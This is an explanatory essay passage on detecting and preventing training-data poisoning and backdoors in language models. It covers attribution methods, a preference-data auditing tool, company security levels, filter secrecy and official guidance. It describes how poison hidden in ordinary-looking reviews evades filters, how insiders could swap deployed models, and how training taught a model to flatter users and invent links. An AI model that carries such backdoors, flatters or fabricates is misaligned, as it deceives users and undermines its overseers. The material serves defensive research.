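A cheaper method follows the training process step by step. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), whose title sums up its proposal, cites work of this kind. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on training example *z*. A training step on that example moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. For a small step, the model's error on some other text *x* then changes by about

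$$-\eta\, \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

If the two directions point the same way, training on *z* also makes *x* more likely. Adding up the effects of every step *t* that used *z* gives its influence on *x*:

$$I(z,x) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(x) \cdot \nabla L_t(z)$$

Here *x* would be the suspicious praise, and the examples with the highest scores would be its most likely causes. The calculation needs copies of the model saved at different points in training. Each direction also has one number for every model parameter, so practical methods have to compress it.

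Normal-looking poison makes the result hard to interpret. If 600 warm reviews contributed equally to the praise, each accounts for less than 0.2% of it, so none stands out. An attacker's review also gets the same score as an identical one from a fan, because the calculation uses only the text and when the model saw it during training.

Combining attribution with provenance partly solves this problem, because the auditor can add up the influence scores for each source. If one supplier provided 5% of the data but accounts for 75% of the total influence on the suspicious answers, the auditor has good reason to investigate that supplier. The auditor can then retrain the model once without the supplier's data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This wouldn't prove bad intent, but it takes far less computation than testing every example.

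Attribution normally starts with bad behaviour that someone has noticed, but testing won't reveal that behaviour if the trigger never comes up. An auditor could instead write an example of the feared behaviour, such as insecure code, and search for training data that would encourage it. Banerjee and Aarne call this targeted retrieval. They expect it to be easier than finding every kind of poison, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short, but they present it as an open problem.

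Researchers would also like to catch problems before training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a programme that would use early signals from a training run to forecast unsafe behaviour and intervene. Researchers would need to understand the learning process precisely enough to tell when and why a run is going wrong.

### Describing what a dataset teaches

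An auditor can also examine what a dataset as a whole would teach a model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) presents a tool that does this for preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse responses. The paper tests the tool on Dolci, the preference dataset used for Olmo 3, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as refusal or religion. The researchers grouped related features into broader concepts and grouped the pairs by what their responses were about. For each pair, a feature scores 1 if it appears only in the preferred response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over the features in a concept to get *u*, then compared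 pairs inside a group *B* with all the others:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

Suppose that, among pairs about *The Glass Orchard*, praise appears only in the preferred response 60% of the time and only in the rejected one 10% of the time, so the average score is 0.5. If the figures for all other pairs are 30% and 25%, their average is 0.05, and Δ is 0.45. Praise is favored much more strongly in pairs about this film than in the other pairs, and a judge that reads one pair at a time could miss that difference.

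To test the tool's predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci and measured how much each concept in its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the tool, which searches for lessons tied to particular kinds of request, such as flattery in answers about physics, had an R² of 0.58. Many of the groups it identified made up only about 0.1% of the data, which the researchers think is often too little to change the model noticeably.

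The tool also found real flaws in the Dolci data. In some pairs the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model was indeed easier to persuade to give harmful answers. Other pairs taught it to flatter users who asked about speculative physics and to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

These flaws occurred naturally in one dataset, and the R² values measure predictions across many concepts, not the share of deliberately hidden poison the tool would find. The tool looks promising for slanted answers about a film or a politician, because they involve concepts that a model already represents. It may be of little use for number lists from an owl-loving teacher, which contain no recognisable concept to name.

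The researchers did poison data in another experiment, to test remedies. They altered the responses to 5% of the requests in the fine-tuning and preference data to teach the model traits such as bringing up goblins. Goblins then appeared in half of its answers on one set of tests. Several changes to the training process greatly reduced the traits. The researchers knew each trait in advance and had separate examples of it, so the experiment shows what a developer can do after correctly identifying the problem.

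Even a correct diagnosis didn't always lead to a fix. The researchers tried to suppress four of the undesirable behaviours tied to particular requests, but only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Another of the four was writing fan fiction on questionable themes. Removing the relevant preference pairs didn't solve it, and the team found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. An auditor who checks only the last dataset can therefore miss where a behaviour started.

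### Which controls to build first

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sorts companies by their security measures.

| Level | Audits trained models | Prevents unapproved replacement of widely used models | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
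| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | Not reliably | No |

The note's author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C but gives no evidence about any of them. The author considers Plan C the most dangerous of the three plans, yet would put only about 5% of additional research effort into it, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A. The share is small because the author thinks fixing Plan C takes ordinary security work, not new machine-learning methods.

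The choice between Plan A and Plan B depends on when extremely capable AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, companies may not have had time to build full data records, and research for Plan B would be urgent. If it takes longer, Forethought expects most companies to reach Plan A, partly because AI could do much of the engineering. Forethought sees Plan B as a temporary measure at best.

Banerjee and Aarne instead treat poisoned data as the main route of attack. They want investment in infrastructure security, data audits, model audits and monitoring of deployed models all at once. If Forethought's suspicion is right, Banerjee and Aarne's emphasis on data looks premature for some companies. An insider who can replace the deployed model doesn't need to poison anything, and even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't reveal the replacement.

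That justifies securing the deployed model first, but not putting off record-keeping, because nobody can reliably reconstruct two years later who approved a file. The basic records also need little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would fill about 124 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Other controls require far more resources. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving a snapshot of the model at every training step, so that an auditor could follow exactly how it changed. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one snapshot takes 64 gigabytes. A run of 100,000 steps would need 6.4 million gigabytes, not counting the other information they would like to save. They acknowledge this would probably create a storage bottleneck.

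Most controls are a burden mainly because they take people's time. Researchers constantly try new data mixtures, and waiting for a second signature on each would slow them down. Banerjee and Aarne say this friction keeps companies from adopting many of the measures. A developer could reduce it by letting small experiments run freely and requiring full records only for models it plans to release, as long as no data moves from the experiments into those models without approval.

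### Whether to keep filters secret

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters confidential, because an attacker who doesn't know how a filter works will find it harder to write poison that passes. They also suggest dividing the work among teams so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system. They concede that teams that can't share information work more slowly and may build worse filters, and that the few people who know the whole system gain a great deal of power.

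The NSA would like developers to attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Customers could then review those claims before adopting a model.

Graf and colleagues could show that Olmo 3's filters hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones only because its developers had published them. Keeping filters secret gives the least protection against the poison that is hardest to detect. An attacker who writes an ordinary warm review doesn't need to know a filter's threshold, because any filter that removed the review would also remove honest ones like it.

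A developer could combine the two positions by withholding exact settings from the public, giving an independent auditor full access, and publishing the error rates that the auditor measures. More than one person inside the company would still need to understand the whole system, or a single insider could weaken it without anyone noticing.

### Official guidance and company practice

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but parts address developers of large models. For those developers, the NSA describes filtering as a matter of best effort and says prescribing exact methods is impractical because research is moving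 too fast.

The NSA's advice on provenance is sound, but some of its other advice doesn't suit normal-looking poison. It recommends removing statistical outliers, but ordinary reviews aren't outliers. When there are only a few poisoned examples, it recommends adding clean data to outnumber them. Yet Souly and colleagues found that a few were enough however much clean data surrounded them, and in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean data of the same kind made the backdoor stronger. The NSA also treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a more likely sign of an attack than a gradual one, although a good backdoor causes no visible change in ordinary performance. It does acknowledge that edits which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

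The NSA guidance takes its stages of an AI system's life from NIST's risk management framework, which is also voluntary. Banerjee and Aarne ask NIST to write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, covering data provenance, approval by more than one person and monitoring for insider threats. The standards would have three levels. The first would protect against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the third against a state operation with 1,000 people and a budget approaching $1 billion.

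Some developers, including those of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, publish their training data and describe how they prepared it, so outsiders can search the data and test the filters. To tell whether an employee tampered with a file before its release, outsiders would also need the developer's internal approvals and logs.

Under an accord signed with the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls are to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from breaking into other systems. That account doesn't mention the integrity of training data.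 A company could reasonably count poisoned data as a threat to alignment and cover it in its controls, but the commitments as reported don't require it to.

The companies also agreed to announce a roadmap for the controls by 31 December 2026, which may provide more detail. They are to hire external auditors by the same date, and those auditors could ask to see hashes, approvals and supplier records. However, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
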